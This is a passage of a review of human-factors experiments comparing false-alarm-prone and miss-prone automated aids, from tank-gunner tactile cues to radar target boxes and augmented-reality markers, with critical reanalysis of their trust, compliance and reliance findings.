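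People complied more with the miss-prone aid than with the false-alarm-prone one, but relied more on the false-alarm-prone aid. Because they trusted the two aids about equally, this pattern is hard to explain if one general trust governs both responses. Yamani also reports that trust mediated the effect of errors on compliance but not on reliance, as Chancey and Handley had found. Trust can help explain why people complied less with imperfect aids than with the perfect one, but not why they complied less with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the miss-prone one.

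However, these results are weaker evidence for two separate responses than they appear, because agreement rates depend partly on what people can see for themselves. A participant who ignored the aid and judged every case correctly by eye would agree with alerts exactly as often as the alerts were right. That participant would score lower on compliance with a false-alarm-prone aid without having reacted to its errors. Reliance would fall with a miss-prone aid for the same reason.

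The same measure gives the same crossover in the 2007 experiment. Participants agreed with about 67% of all the false-alarm-prone aid's alerts and 100% of the miss-prone aid's. They agreed with 92% of the false-alarm-prone aid's silences and about 48% of the miss-prone aid's. Yet false alarms did spill over in that experiment, which showed up only in the tracking errors on the joystick task.

The 2026 experiment therefore does not overturn the earlier finding. It gives good evidence that equally visible errors reduce trust in an aid by about the same amount, but it does not show whether false alarms make people look at the raw scene more often when the aid is silent. In Yamani's summary, misses lowered reliance more than false alarms did, so false alarms may still have had a smaller effect on reliance. To settle the question, an experiment would need to match the visibility of the errors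 and also track attention, through eye movements or performance on a second task.

The result has two other limitations. Yamani calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high, and the group planned to use a more reliable system in its next experiment. Chancey and Yamani both worked on the research behind the 2016 findings, Yamani as a dissertation committee member, so the repeated mediation result comes from overlapping teams.

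### Errors that look easy or dangerous

People can judge errors differently even when the errors are equally noticeable. Madhavan and colleagues (2006) studied target-detection aids that made mistakes on images people found easy, hard, or both. According to Müller's (2025) summary in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, people distrusted the aids and underestimated their reliability when the aids failed on images that looked easy. People seem to judge what a machine should detect by what they can see themselves. Easy misses and easy false alarms affected trust about equally, which agrees with the 2026 result.

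This may help explain the Illinois results. In the flights with gauge alarms, participants could spot a false alarm at a glance, so each one looked like an error that no competent system would make. A battlefield search has some of the same imbalance. Soldiers would often miss the same targets that a recogniser misses, but when it marks an obvious rock, every soldier who checks the alert sees the mistake. Even if people react equally strongly to equally obvious errors, more of the obvious errors will usually be false alarms.

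Müller's own experiments examined how people judge such errors when a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm. A train that fails to detect a person on the track may kill them, while a false detection may only make the train brake and run late. Müller therefore doubted that raters would judge false alarms more harshly than misses. In the first experiment, 33 people watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone that a simulated AI had supposedly detected. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job.

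All the errors in this experiment were misses. Perfect detection earned an average rating of 95. Missing even a person who was hard to see lowered the rating to 66, and missing someone in plain view lowered it to 54. Raters also scored whole sequences lower than the average of the individual images in them. For obvious misses, the sequence scored 54 and the images averaged 69, so a few misses lowered the AI's overall rating disproportionately.

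The danger to the missed person affected ratings most. When that person was hard to see, the AI's average rating was 36 if they were on the tracks close to the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. The instructions told participants that the AI only detected people and could not judge risk, but they still rated it lower when the missed person was at greater risk. In the second experiment, which included false alarms, participants' written explanations of their ratings mentioned a miss in 30% of trials and a false alarm in 28%, so they noticed both.

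Müller's participants rated a system without driving a train, so their ratings are evidence about trust rather than about what an operator would do. Still, if people weigh errors by their consequences, the results of a gauge-monitoring experiment won't carry over directly to weapons. A crew looking for an ambush may judge an aid mainly by the attackers it misses. A soldier deciding whether to shoot has reason to fear a false alarm at least as much as a miss, because it could lead to the death of a civilian or a comrade. Neither the 2007 nor the 2026 experiment involved stakes of that kind.

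In *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a dissertation that used a simulated farm vehicle with collision warnings, people rated the system as less reliable and trusted it less when its errors were more recent. Two operators who have seen the same aid make the same number of errors could therefore trust it differently when a target appears.

### Distrust that spreads between machines

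The best recent evidence that trust is general comes from experiments with more than one machine. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, a master's thesis by the lead author of the drone experiment, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones flying to set locations while they also managed a collision-avoidance aid. One drone was perfectly reliable. The other was 60% or 90% reliable and made either false alarms or misses. When the other drone was 60% reliable, participants trusted and used the perfect one less. Rice and Geels-Blair (2010) had already suggested that people trust or distrust a system as a whole.

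If distrust can spread from one drone to another, distrust of an aid's alerts could plausibly spread to its silences. This may not happen in every setting, and the results of Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that distrust spreads less easily from silences to alerts. The spread can also be rational, since an operator with little time may be unable to track each drone's record separately, and two drones from the same maker may well share a fault.

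In a vehicle or command post that combines several detectors, lowering one sensor's threshold to catch more targets could also lead crews to doubt a second sensor that rarely raises a false alarm. Experiments with a single aid can't measure this loss of trust, which would come on top of any time the crew lost to the first sensor's false alerts.

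## A tank gunner who also controls a robot

The aids in the drone flights mostly monitored gauges, and those in the later experiments detected digits, baggage threats or converging aircraft. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) compared false alarms with misses in an aid that pointed to enemy soldiers around a simulated tank. Jessie Chen worked for the US Army Research Laboratory and Peter Terrence for the University of Central Florida.

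The experiment grew out of a staffing problem. The Army was planning a new tank with a commander, a driver and a gunner. The tank's platoon would also have a robot, an unmanned ground vehicle, but no soldier whose only job was to control it. An Army workload analysis from 2005 suggested giving the robot to the gunner, who was overloaded least often. But in the same analysis, the gunner sometimes stopped looking for attackers in order to control the robot, and was overloaded whenever it needed steering by remote control. When Chen and a colleague then tested the arrangement in a simulator, adding the robot reduced the gunners' detection of targets by about 30%.

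### A perfect aid and the civilians it ignored

An aid that looked for attackers might recover some of that loss. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* describes a 2007 experiment in which the two researchers tested such an aid, which made no errors. Twenty students each made six simulated drives of about 15 minutes, with ten enemy soldiers and ten unarmed civilians in each drive. They used a joystick to turn the gunner's view through a full circle and to fire at the enemies, who wore uniforms and carried guns. They also called out any civilians they saw. On a second screen they controlled a robot that searched for targets elsewhere, and every 33 seconds a recorded voice gave them a small reasoning or memory problem, in place of radio talk with the crew.

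The aid's alerts came through a belt with eight vibrating units spaced evenly around the waist. A buzz at the spine meant an enemy was directly behind. As the gunner swung the view to the right, the buzz moved along the right side of the body, and when it reached the unit above the navel, the enemy should have been on the screen. On some drives, a small diagram of the vehicle on the gunner's screen also showed the direction. The gunner still had to find the person, decide whether he was hostile and fire.

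With the alerts, the students found about 84% of the enemies, far more than without them. They also found more targets while steering the robot, answered more of the spoken questions correctly and rated their workload lower. The belt seems to have helped mainly by signalling when to switch from the robot back to the gun, so they no longer had to keep checking all round the vehicle.

But the aid marked only enemies, and the students reported 28% of the civilians when they had it, compared with 45% without it. The drop was greatest with the belt alone and smaller with the belt and the diagram together, possibly because the diagram drew their eyes to the gunnery screen.

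Chen treated the loss as over-reliance. By Meyer's standard, though, the gunners were right to assume there were no enemies when the aid gave no alert, since it never missed one. The aid didn't search for civilians, so a gunner who looked away whenever it gave no alert would overlook them. Experiments with headset displays have found a similar loss in detecting targets that the aid leaves unmarked.

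### Eighteen alerts or two

For the 2008 experiment, Chen and Terrence recruited 24 students, whose average age was 22, and gave half of them a false-alarm-prone aid and half a miss-prone one. The students trained for about two and a half hours and then made three drives. Both aids used the belt and the diagram.

| Per drive | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 10 | 2 |
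| False alarms | 8 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 8 |
| Correct rejections | 2 | 10 |
| Alerts | 18 | 2 |
| PPV | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | 100% | 56% |

These counts are those of the 2007 Illinois gauge experiment divided by four, so the two studies compared aids with the same predictive values. A gunner with the false-alarm-prone aid got an alert every 50 seconds on average, and nearly half the alerts were false. A gunner with the miss-prone aid got two alerts in 15 minutes. A gunner who searched only when the belt buzzed could find all ten enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid but just two with the miss-prone one.

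Both aids were 60% reliable, a level Chen chose to magnify any effects. As in the Illinois flights, this figure depends on how the experimenters counted the occasions without a target. In this study, they counted ten per drive.

The experimenters told the students that the aid was unreliable. They don't mention any feedback about missed targets, so a gunner who was busy with the robot could pass several unmarked enemies and never learn of them. That makes the experiment a better test of complacency than the Illinois gauge experiment, which showed participants every miss.

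Each drive had a different robot task. In the easiest, the robot drove itself while the student watched its video and called out targets. In the semi-autonomous task the robot also drove itself, but the student had to examine still images from its scans, mark each target on a map and send a report. In the remote-driving task the student had to steer the robot with a joystick as well as find and report targets. The average workload rating was 61 for the first task, 70 for the second and 78 for the third.

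| Robot task | Aid | Enemies found | Civilians found | Robot's targets found | Spoken questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | False-alarm-prone | 78% | 33% | 91% | 80% |
| Monitoring | Miss-prone | 61% | 58% | 91% | 87% |
| Semi-autonomous | False-alarm-prone | 55% | 44% | 64% | 77% |
| Semi-autonomous | Miss-prone | 53% | 47% | 74% | 81% |
| Remote driving | False-alarm-prone | 64% | 32% | 77% | 78% |
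| Remote driving | Miss-prone | 50% | 41% | 64% | 81% |

Over the three drives, gunners with the false-alarm-prone aid found 66% of the enemies and those with the miss-prone aid found 55%, a difference that was not significant. Neither group simply followed its aid. Gunners with the false-alarm-prone aid failed to find about a third of the enemies even though it pointed to all of them, and those with the miss-prone aid found more than half even though it pointed to only 20%.

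Chen later combined the semi-autonomous and remote-driving results with those from the matching drives in the perfect-aid experiment. In the combined analysis, gunners with the miss-prone aid found significantly fewer enemies than gunners with either the perfect or the false-alarm-prone aid. The 2008 experiment had no group without an aid, so it can't show whether either imperfect aid was better than none.

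The Illinois flights suggested that misses would harm the gunner's other work, but this happened only when the students steered the robot themselves. In that task, they found 64% of the robot's targets with the miss-prone aid and 77% with the false-alarm-prone one, a significant difference. In the semi-autonomous task the miss-prone group did better, though not significantly, and in the monitoring task the two groups did equally well.

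### Gunners who rated their attention control low

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results about whether false alarms do more harm than misses. Chen and Terrence thought the conflict might come from differences between people, particularly in how well they can focus their attention and switch it between tasks. They measured this ability with a questionnaire in which students rated 21 statements, such as "I have trouble carrying on two conversations at once", from "almost never" to "always". They split the students at the median into high and low groups.

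According to the 2008 report, students who rated their attention control low found more enemies with the false-alarm-prone aid, while those who rated it high found more with the miss-prone aid. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the type of aid) depends on another (attention control). Its test statistic, F, compares the size of the effect with the variation among people, and here it had to exceed about 4.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level. F was 7.36 for enemies found and 4.80 for the robot's targets. The interaction was not significant for the spoken questions.

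Chen and Terrence explain the pattern through compliance and reliance. They say the low group acted on the alerts, which worked well when the belt buzzed for every enemy but badly when it buzzed for only two. With the miss-prone aid, the low group found 60% of the enemies while monitoring the robot, 49% in the semi-autonomous task and 40% while steering the robot. The high group found 62%, 60% and 64%. If everyone found the two marked enemies, then while steering the robot the low group found about two of the eight unmarked ones, and the high group found more than four. So the low group was still searching for unmarked enemies, but much less than it needed to.

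The high group had the opposite problem with the false-alarm-prone aid. These gunners found about 60% of the enemies, although the belt had pointed to all of them, and Chen and Terrence conclude that they did not comply with the alerts. If so, this is a cry-wolf effect. Some gunners may instead have turned towards an enemy and failed to see him. Even with the perfect aid, students missed about one enemy in six.

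The two groups didn't differ in how much they said they trusted the aid. Chen and Terrence suggest that self-confidence may explain why they used it differently. They cite Lee and Moray (1994), who found that operators tend to use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and to work manually otherwise. The tank experiment didn't measure self-confidence, but the questionnaire asks people to judge their own abilities, so it may partly measure confidence. If so, the high group may have ignored alerts because they believed they could manage alone, whether or not they really were better at dividing their attention. In the team's earlier studies, questionnaire scores were only weakly related to how well people did several tasks at once.

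### Groups of one

The researchers also divided the students by spatial ability, using three tests, including one on comparing rotated cubes. Students with higher scores found more enemies. Two aids, two levels of attention control and two levels of spatial ability made eight groups, and the 24 students were spread unevenly across them. The table gives the average share of enemies found over the three drives, calculated from Chen and Terrence's figures, with the number of students in brackets.

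| | False-alarm-prone aid, low attention control | False-alarm-prone aid, high attention control | Miss-prone aid, low attention control | Miss-prone aid, high attention control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower spatial ability | 66% (4) | 38% (2) | 48% (2) | 57% (4) |
| Higher spatial ability | 100% (1) | 69% (5) | 50% (5) | 83% (1) |
| Average, each student counted equally | 73% | 60% | 50% | 62% |
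| Average, each spatial-ability group counted equally | 83% | 53% | 49% | 70% |

Two of the eight groups consist of one student each. When the groups count equally, each of these students has as much weight as the four others who used the same aid and had the same level of attention control. Chen and Terrence wrote that the low group did about as well with the false-alarm-prone aid as people had done with the perfect one, which fits the 83% in the bottom row. But that figure depends heavily on one student who found every enemy on all three drives, while the other four averaged 66%.

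The two ways of averaging may also explain why the published accounts differ. In the 2008 report, the high group does better with the miss-prone aid, as in the bottom row (70% against 53%). In *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, the high group performs similarly with both aids, as it does when each student counts equally (62% against 60%). Counting each student equally also halves the interaction, from about 51 percentage points to 25. The remaining interaction comes almost entirely from the low group's poor performance with the miss-prone aid.

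Some evidence supports the original claim. Among students with similar spatial ability, those with low attention control did better than those with high attention control when both used the false-alarm-prone aid, and worse when both used the miss-prone aid. This holds in all four comparisons, but each includes a group of only one or two people.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The Army would need a much larger sample before it chose gunners by questionnaire or gave different gunners different thresholds. The result also can't yet explain why earlier studies disagreed, since the Illinois researchers did not report their participants' attention control. Chen and Terrence recommend that future studies test how well people switch attention, in addition to asking them.

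### Where the gunners were looking

Chen and Terrence used the civilians to estimate how much attention gunners gave the gunnery screen, because nobody tracked the gunners' eyes. Neither aid marked civilians, so gunners had to spot them unprompted. Gunners with the miss-prone aid found 49% of them, and gunners with the false-alarm-prone aid found 36%. The gap was widest in the monitoring task, when gunners had the most attention to spare. The direction of the gap fits Meyer's account, since gunners who keep searching for unmarked enemies should also see more civilians. But the overall difference between the aids was not significant.

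The 2008 report adds that attention control also affected how many civilians participants found with each aid. The group with low attention control found about as many with either aid, while the high group found significantly more with the miss-prone one. This would mean that only the high group adjusted its search to suit the aid. However, the F for this interaction was 3.602, below the 4.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. The probability of a result at least this large by chance is about 8%, not under 5% as the report states and the later chapter repeats. With this correction, the interaction is significant for two of the four performance measures (enemies and the robot's targets), whereas the report's conclusion claims it for every measure except the spoken questions.

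The number of civilians people found also helps show whether false alarms make people rely less on an aid's silence, as they did in the Illinois gauge experiment. Neither the perfect aid nor the false-alarm-prone aid ever missed an enemy, but if false alarms make people distrust an aid in general, people with the false-alarm-prone aid should search more and find more civilians than people with the perfect aid. In the semi-autonomous and remote-driving tasks, they found 38% of the civilians, compared with 28% for people with the perfect aid and 45% for people with no aid.

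That fits a partial spillover, but the comparison is rough because different students took part in the two experiments and the 28% includes drives with the belt alone, which had the lowest rate. When Chen analysed the civilians from both experiments together, the robot task and its interaction with attention control had significant effects, but the chapter reports no such effect for the type of aid.

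The number of civilians a gunner spots is also an imperfect measure of attention. Eight false alarms on each drive directed the gunner's view towards ground with no enemy on it, so a gunner could watch the screen closely and still miss a civilian on the other side of the vehicle.

The experiment leaves out the most serious consequence of a false alarm, shooting someone who isn't an enemy. The researchers counted the people gunners detected and did not report any shots at civilians. The false alarms occurred when there was no target, and the enemies' uniforms and guns made them easy to tell from civilians. A real recogniser may well mark a civilian carrying something that looks like a weapon, and the gunner would then have to overrule an alert with a person in view.

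### Four robots and a route planner

In a later study, *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), participants managed four ground robots with help from RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended new routes as the situation changed. The agent was prone either to false alarms or to misses and was either 60% or 90% reliable. A false alarm here would be advice to change a route that needed no change, and a miss would be a failure to recommend a necessary change. Participants also looked for targets, in some cases with friendly soldiers cluttering the scene, while they monitored gauges and answered messages.

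The kind of error affected the tasks that required visual scanning, namely finding targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. According to the Army's report, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, attention control affected communication and gauge monitoring more than target detection and route editing. In the tank experiment, by contrast, the interaction with attention control was significant for finding targets but not for communication. Chen and colleagues don't list a reversal between people with high and low attention control among their main results.

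The pattern from the tank therefore did not clearly reappear, but the experiment was not a direct repetition because RoboLeader planned routes rather than detecting enemies. The advantage of spatial ability was more consistent. People with higher spatial scores did better at finding targets and editing routes, as higher-scoring gunners had at finding enemies.

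## Computer markers on battlefield images

Many recognisers draw a marker on the image, directly over the suspected target. A correct marker saves the viewer most of the search, but a false one draws attention to a rock or a house, which the viewer must then rule out. Military laboratories have tested such markers since at least 1980, at first on radar and infrared images. More recent experiments simulate augmented reality (AR), in which a display lays computer graphics over the soldier's view of the real scene.

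### Boxes on radar images

During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces hunted for Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, but there was no evidence that they destroyed any. A launcher could drive away within three to five minutes of firing. The US Air Force hoped that software could pick out such launchers in radar images from its F-15E aircraft. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) tested how much the software helped people who looked at the same images.

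The experimenters used real images from flights over a Florida air base. Each one showed a Scud launcher, a truck that resembled it on radar and a communications van. The vehicles stood in an open field, beside a line of trees or among scattered pines. The launcher was hardest to pick out among the pines because of radar reflections from the trees. The experimenters drew white boxes around the four spots in each image that the software scored highest. Twelve volunteers from an Air Force base in Ohio clicked on the spot where they thought the launcher stood and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They judged 180 images with boxes and the same 180 without.

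Each image had four boxes, and one of them covered the launcher in two thirds of the images, so only one box in six was right, a PPV of about 17%. On average, participants found the launcher in 79% of the images with or without the boxes, and took about the same time. Only their confidence changed, rising from 4.1 to 4.4. See and colleagues then sorted the images by what the boxes covered.

| Launcher correctly located | Open field | Treeline | Scattered pines | All sites |
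|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and the truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

The researchers concluded that people do worse with four false boxes than with no boxes, and best when most of the boxes cover vehicles. But the "no boxes" row averages all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers a different set of 60. The software may have failed on the images in which people also found the launcher hardest to see. Since the boxes made no difference over the full set, the figures fit two explanations equally well. Good boxes may have helped about as much as bad ones hurt, or the boxes may have had little effect and some images were harder. Comparing results for each set of 60 with and without its boxes would show which explanation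 is right.

The same caution applies to a more worrying pattern. Among the pines, participants who saw boxes on the launcher and the truck were more confident but, if anything, found the launcher less often. Their average confidence was 4.3, compared with 3.1 without boxes, and they located the launcher in 53% of the images rather than 63%.

Boxes on all three vehicles gave better results than boxes on two, although the launcher had a box in both cases. See and colleagues suggest that people trust software that confuses one vehicle with another more than software that marks trees. The briefing may also have contributed, because it described three bright, closely spaced spots as one of the best signs of a target, and three boxes in a cluster would have pointed to the group.

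See and colleagues chose to show no more than four boxes on the basis of earlier experiments. In a 1986 simulation by Jauer and colleagues, operators chose the right target with a probability of 0.67 when they had no cues, and did no better with cues that included three false alarms per image. With one false alarm per image the probability rose to 0.90, and with none to 0.93. Fulkerson (1980) always cued the true target but added one, four or eight false alarms, and only the cues with one false alarm were significantly better than unaided search. Participants said they were most comfortable with a moderate number of false alarms and found too few disconcerting. See and colleagues concluded from this literature that, as a rule of thumb, a cueing device should find at least 70% of targets and raise at most four false alarms per image, though Jauer's results suggest that four is too many.

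### Tanks, houses and false markers

Two decades later, researchers working with the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, compared false markers with missing ones. One of them, Samuel Monfort, doubted that the 70% crossover, an average over many kinds of study, would hold for soldiers searching for vehicles. His 2017 doctoral dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, looked for factors that shift it. *Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018) described an experiment in which 140 people searched for tanks in pictures of grassland with trees and buildings.

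The participants were 83 students and 57 online workers, none of them soldiers. They had to click on every tank as quickly and accurately as they could, with no time limit. They first searched nine scenes without markers, which gave a baseline for each person. They then searched 54 scenes in six blocks, and in each block a different "system" placed small tank icons in the scenes. The systems were 25%, 40%, 55%, 70%, 85% or 100% reliable. Each block had one scene for each number of targets from zero to eight, for a total of 36 targets per block.

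One group saw markers prone to false alarms, and the other saw markers prone to misses. The experimenters lowered reliability by replacing marked tanks with marked houses for the first group and by removing markers from tanks for the second. At 25% reliability, the first group saw nine tanks and 27 houses, all marked, while the second saw 36 tanks, only nine of them marked. Reliability therefore equals PPV for the false-alarm-prone markers and the hit rate for the miss-prone ones.

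Participants with false-alarm-prone markers were more than four times as likely to miss a tank as those with miss-prone markers, and twice as likely to click on something that wasn't a tank. Even a fairly small share of false markers made participants miss more tanks than they had with no markers. Participants with miss-prone markers never missed more tanks than they had with no markers, even when three quarters of the tanks were unmarked.

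Meyer's analysis predicts almost the reverse. The false-alarm-prone markers never missed a tank, so a rational participant could have ignored the rest of the scene and checked only whether each marker sat above a tank or a house. Participants with miss-prone markers had to search the whole scene, and did. They took longer as the markers missed more tanks, although they were never significantly slower than without markers. They also reported a greater drain on their mental resources. Participants with false-alarm-prone markers spent less time on each scene as the number of false markers increased.

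Monfort and colleagues suggest that the clutter of false markers overwhelmed people, who then "gave up" and clicked with less care. Clutter is an unlikely cause, because every block in the false-alarm-prone group had 36 markers, whether they sat above 36 tanks or above nine tanks and 27 houses. Shorter searches are also weaker evidence of giving up than they seem, because a block with fewer tanks needs fewer clicks.

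The result for wrong clicks has a similar problem. Monfort and colleagues report that as reliability fell, people accepted more false markers and fewer true ones, whereas a cry-wolf effect should have reduced both. But they measured participants' false alarms as the share of clicks that landed on something other than a tank, which rises when there are fewer tanks to click on. If someone clicked on every tank and 5% of the marked houses, about 1% of their clicks would be wrong in the 85% block, which had 30 tanks and six marked houses. In the 25% block, with nine tanks and 27 marked houses, about 13% would be wrong, although the person had not become any more willing to believe a marker.

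The increase in missed tanks is better evidence, because the experimenters measured misses per tank. Some of the increase may still come from the experiment's design, since people tend to overlook targets more often when there are few to find. A cleaner experiment would keep the number of tanks constant and add marked houses.

False markers did more harm at long range. Participants missed more of the far tanks than the near ones, and the gap was much larger when the markers were prone to false alarms. They also clicked on marked houses more often when the houses were far away. At long range a viewer sees too little detail to overrule the aid. Monfort and colleagues therefore propose that if an aid isn't reliable enough at long range, designers might have it mark only close targets and tell soldiers to concentrate on the distant ones.

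That proposal would remove the aid where people most need help. In the radar experiment, boxes on all three vehicles seemed to help most among the pines, where unaided people did worst. When targets are harder to find, a good aid can help more and a bad one can do more harm, because the viewer is less able to find the target alone or to reject a false marker. Whether to mark distant targets should therefore depend on how well the detector performs at that distance.

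The finding that miss-prone markers did no harm also applies only to narrow conditions. No tank stood behind a tree or a building, and participants could search for as long as they liked, so they could make up for missing markers by looking harder. Monfort and colleagues acknowledge that the result might reverse in a harder search. Extra time doesn't help a soldier who can't see a camouflaged vehicle without help. The experiment didn't include markers that sit beside the target instead of over it. The same laboratory studied that error separately in *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019), which examined how precisely a marker must be placed to help.

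### Trust ratings and a threshold the soldier can change

After each block, participants rated their trust in the system they had just used. The two kinds of marker affected trust to a similar extent across the reliability levels, and participants never trusted either kind more than they trusted themselves. The 2026 drone experiment likewise found that false alarms and misses lowered trust by similar amounts. The new finding here is that participants performed very differently with two aids they trusted about equally.

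The participants were not necessarily mistaken. The trust questions were about the system, and at each level both systems made the same number of errors. But asking soldiers how much they trust the aid won't show which setting suits them. Monfort and colleagues infer that people are at least partly unaware of the harm from false markers.

The gap matters because some sensors then in development were to let soldiers adjust the detection threshold themselves. A soldier who fears an ambush has good reason to lower it, since a missed attacker may kill him and a false marker only makes him look twice. The markers then cover more of the real targets, but also more houses and rocks. If the false markers make him overlook some real targets, he will usually not find out. His trust in the aid falls no further than it would if the aid had missed targets instead, so he has little reason to raise the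 threshold again and may keep the setting that feels safest even though he finds the fewest enemies with it.

Monfort and colleagues recommend limiting how far soldiers can move the system's threshold, training soldiers in its effects, or both. They also advise against long use of false-alarm-prone markers. Soldiers in combat have far stronger motives than students or paid online workers, and may cope well for a while. But many operations involve long periods with little enemy contact, and the effort of checking every marker will eventually wear soldiers down.

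Feedback might reduce the problem. See and colleagues describe a 1991 study by Becker and colleagues in which observers rated the tactical value of simulated recognisers for infrared images and could then compare the markers with the targets' true positions. They gave higher ratings to recognisers with more hits and fewer false alarms. Only two of the 16 versions in the first experiment scored above 50 out of 100, and both had a hit rate of at least 70% and no more than one false alarm per image. So people can recognise the drawbacks of false markers when they see the true positions. However, the study recorded opinions rather than search performance, and soldiers on patrol rarely get to make that comparison.

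The case for limits would be stronger if the researchers had let participants choose a threshold. Each participant in the Fort Belvoir experiment saw only one kind of error, so none of them could compare a lenient setting with a strict one. The two kinds of marker also didn't represent two settings of the same detector, because the number of real tanks changed along with the false markers. The experiment gives a reason to check soldiers' choices against their results, but it doesn't show where the limits should be.

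### Labels that name the vehicle

After finding a vehicle, a soldier has to identify it, and an aid can help by labelling its type. A threshold matters less here, because a wrong label is both a miss for the right type and a false alarm for another. Monfort found in a dissertation that an aid needs a different level of reliability to help with searching for vehicles than with identifying them.

*Simulating human vehicle identification performance with infrared imagery and augmented reality assistance* (Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq, 2019) studied the second of these tasks. Almost three decades earlier, experiments with images of ships had tested identification aids, and See and colleagues' review of those experiments helps show where imperfect labels are useful.

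In a 1990 study by Weisgerber and Savage, people sorted infrared images of ships into seven classes, with suggestions from an aid that was right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. They identified more ships correctly with the aid than without it at every distance, even when half of its suggestions were wrong. Kibbe and Weisgerber (1991) repeated the task with time limits of two, four, six or eight seconds. Accuracy was again higher with the aid, but the improvement was significant only when the aid was right 70% or 90% of the time. The time limit did not affect accuracy, and the best aid saved about 0.3 seconds, which was not significant. Adams (1991) distorted the images and found that the aid helped most when it was highly accurate and the images were badly degraded.

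A label that is right half the time can still help when there are many classes to choose from. With seven classes, a random guess would be right 14% of the time. If the aid's errors are spread evenly over the other six classes, the class it names is six times as likely as any other, which can help a viewer who has already narrowed the choice to two. But an aid that answers only "target" or "no target", and is right half the time when half of the scenes contain a target, gives no information. The seven-class calculation assumes random errors. If an aid consistently mistakes one class for a similar one, its label is least useful for telling those two apart, which is probably where the viewer needs the most help.

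In a 1996 experiment by Entin, Entin and Serfaty, participants looked for target silhouettes against a distorted background, while an aid marked 90% of the targets and either 10% or 40% of the other objects. About half the objects were targets, so the aid with more false alarms had a PPV of about 69%. People did better with that aid than with none, whereas in the Fort Belvoir experiment a false-alarm-prone aid with much the same PPV made participants miss more tanks. One possible reason for the difference is that Entin's participants could check a marker they doubted by requesting more information about the object, such as the target it most resembled.

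A version of the aid that listed the three closest matches gave the best results when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was not. Checking also slowed decisions, which took about 25% longer with either aid than with none in a follow-up experiment. A crew under fire might therefore decide more accurately but too slowly to win the engagement.

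## Headset cues and the targets they leave out

Missing markers did no harm in the untimed searches that Monfort and colleagues tested, but soldiers on patrol rarely have unlimited time. A head-worn display can point them to a target wherever they are looking, and experiments since the late 1990s have found that such cues make searches much faster. Some also found that people often overlook a more important target near the one the display points to.

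### A nuclear device beside a tank

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, asked 16 people to act as scouts in hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. Eight were Army personnel and the rest were civilians from the University of Illinois. Special glasses let them see the symbols that a helmet display would add to the view. On each trial they had to find an object hidden in the terrain, say whether it was friendly or hostile if it was a tank or a soldier, and give its compass bearing. While searching, they had to press a button every few seconds to jam an enemy's radio tracking.

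On some trials the aid showed an arrow that pointed towards the target and turned into a gunsight-like marker when the target came into view. The aid cued every tank, half of the land mines and none of the soldiers, and it never pointed to the wrong place. On one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier, but the aid never cued it. The experimenters told participants that reporting the device took precedence over everything else, and they made it stand out from the background more than the other targets.

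Participants found about 98% of the tanks and soldiers. They found 72% of the devices near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of those near a cued tank. The military and civilian groups showed the same pattern.

Each trial ended with the first object a participant reported, so people who missed the device had usually reported the tank instead. They may still have turned towards the device, because the experimenters had placed it where a participant's view would sweep over it on the way to the tank. When people did notice a device near a cued tank, they reported it sooner than one near a soldier. The arrow therefore brought the device into view earlier but made people less likely to report it.

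This comparison is flawed because a tank may be easier to find than a soldier even without an arrow. If so, part of the 19-point gap comes from the tank itself. Land mines would have been a cleaner test because the aid cued only half of them, but the device never appeared with a mine. Participants found cued mines much faster than uncued ones, but not significantly more often.

How the symbols moved also made some difference. In one version they stayed at fixed places on the display, and in the other they were attached to the landscape, so the marker sat on the target itself. People found the device more often with the attached symbols, but the difference was significant only when the device was near a soldier. Yeh and colleagues suggest that attached symbols help people attend to the display and the world together.

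### When the cue is wrong

The cues in that experiment were always right. The group examined display position in *Target cuing in visual search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) and then turned to unreliable cues. In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000), 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets while doing a second task that involved recognising terrain.

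*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) summarises the group's later work. Soldiers received a cue that was right 85% of the time, either on a hand-held display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped them more when it was right, but did more harm when it pointed to something that wasn't a target. Headset cues also made soldiers less likely to detect important threats that the aid had not cued. Attached symbols may have helped people notice the nuclear device in 1998, but a cue that seems to be part of the world may also be harder to doubt.

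Warden and colleagues tested this idea at Colorado State University with 56 psychology students and a HoloLens 2 headset. The students sat facing 48 small objects made of toy bricks, spread over a half circle at three heights. Before each trial they studied a picture of one object for five seconds, and then had to find it. In one set of 12 trials an arrow pointed to the object, in another a small map marked its position, and in a third the picture stayed in view. They did 12 more trials with no help.

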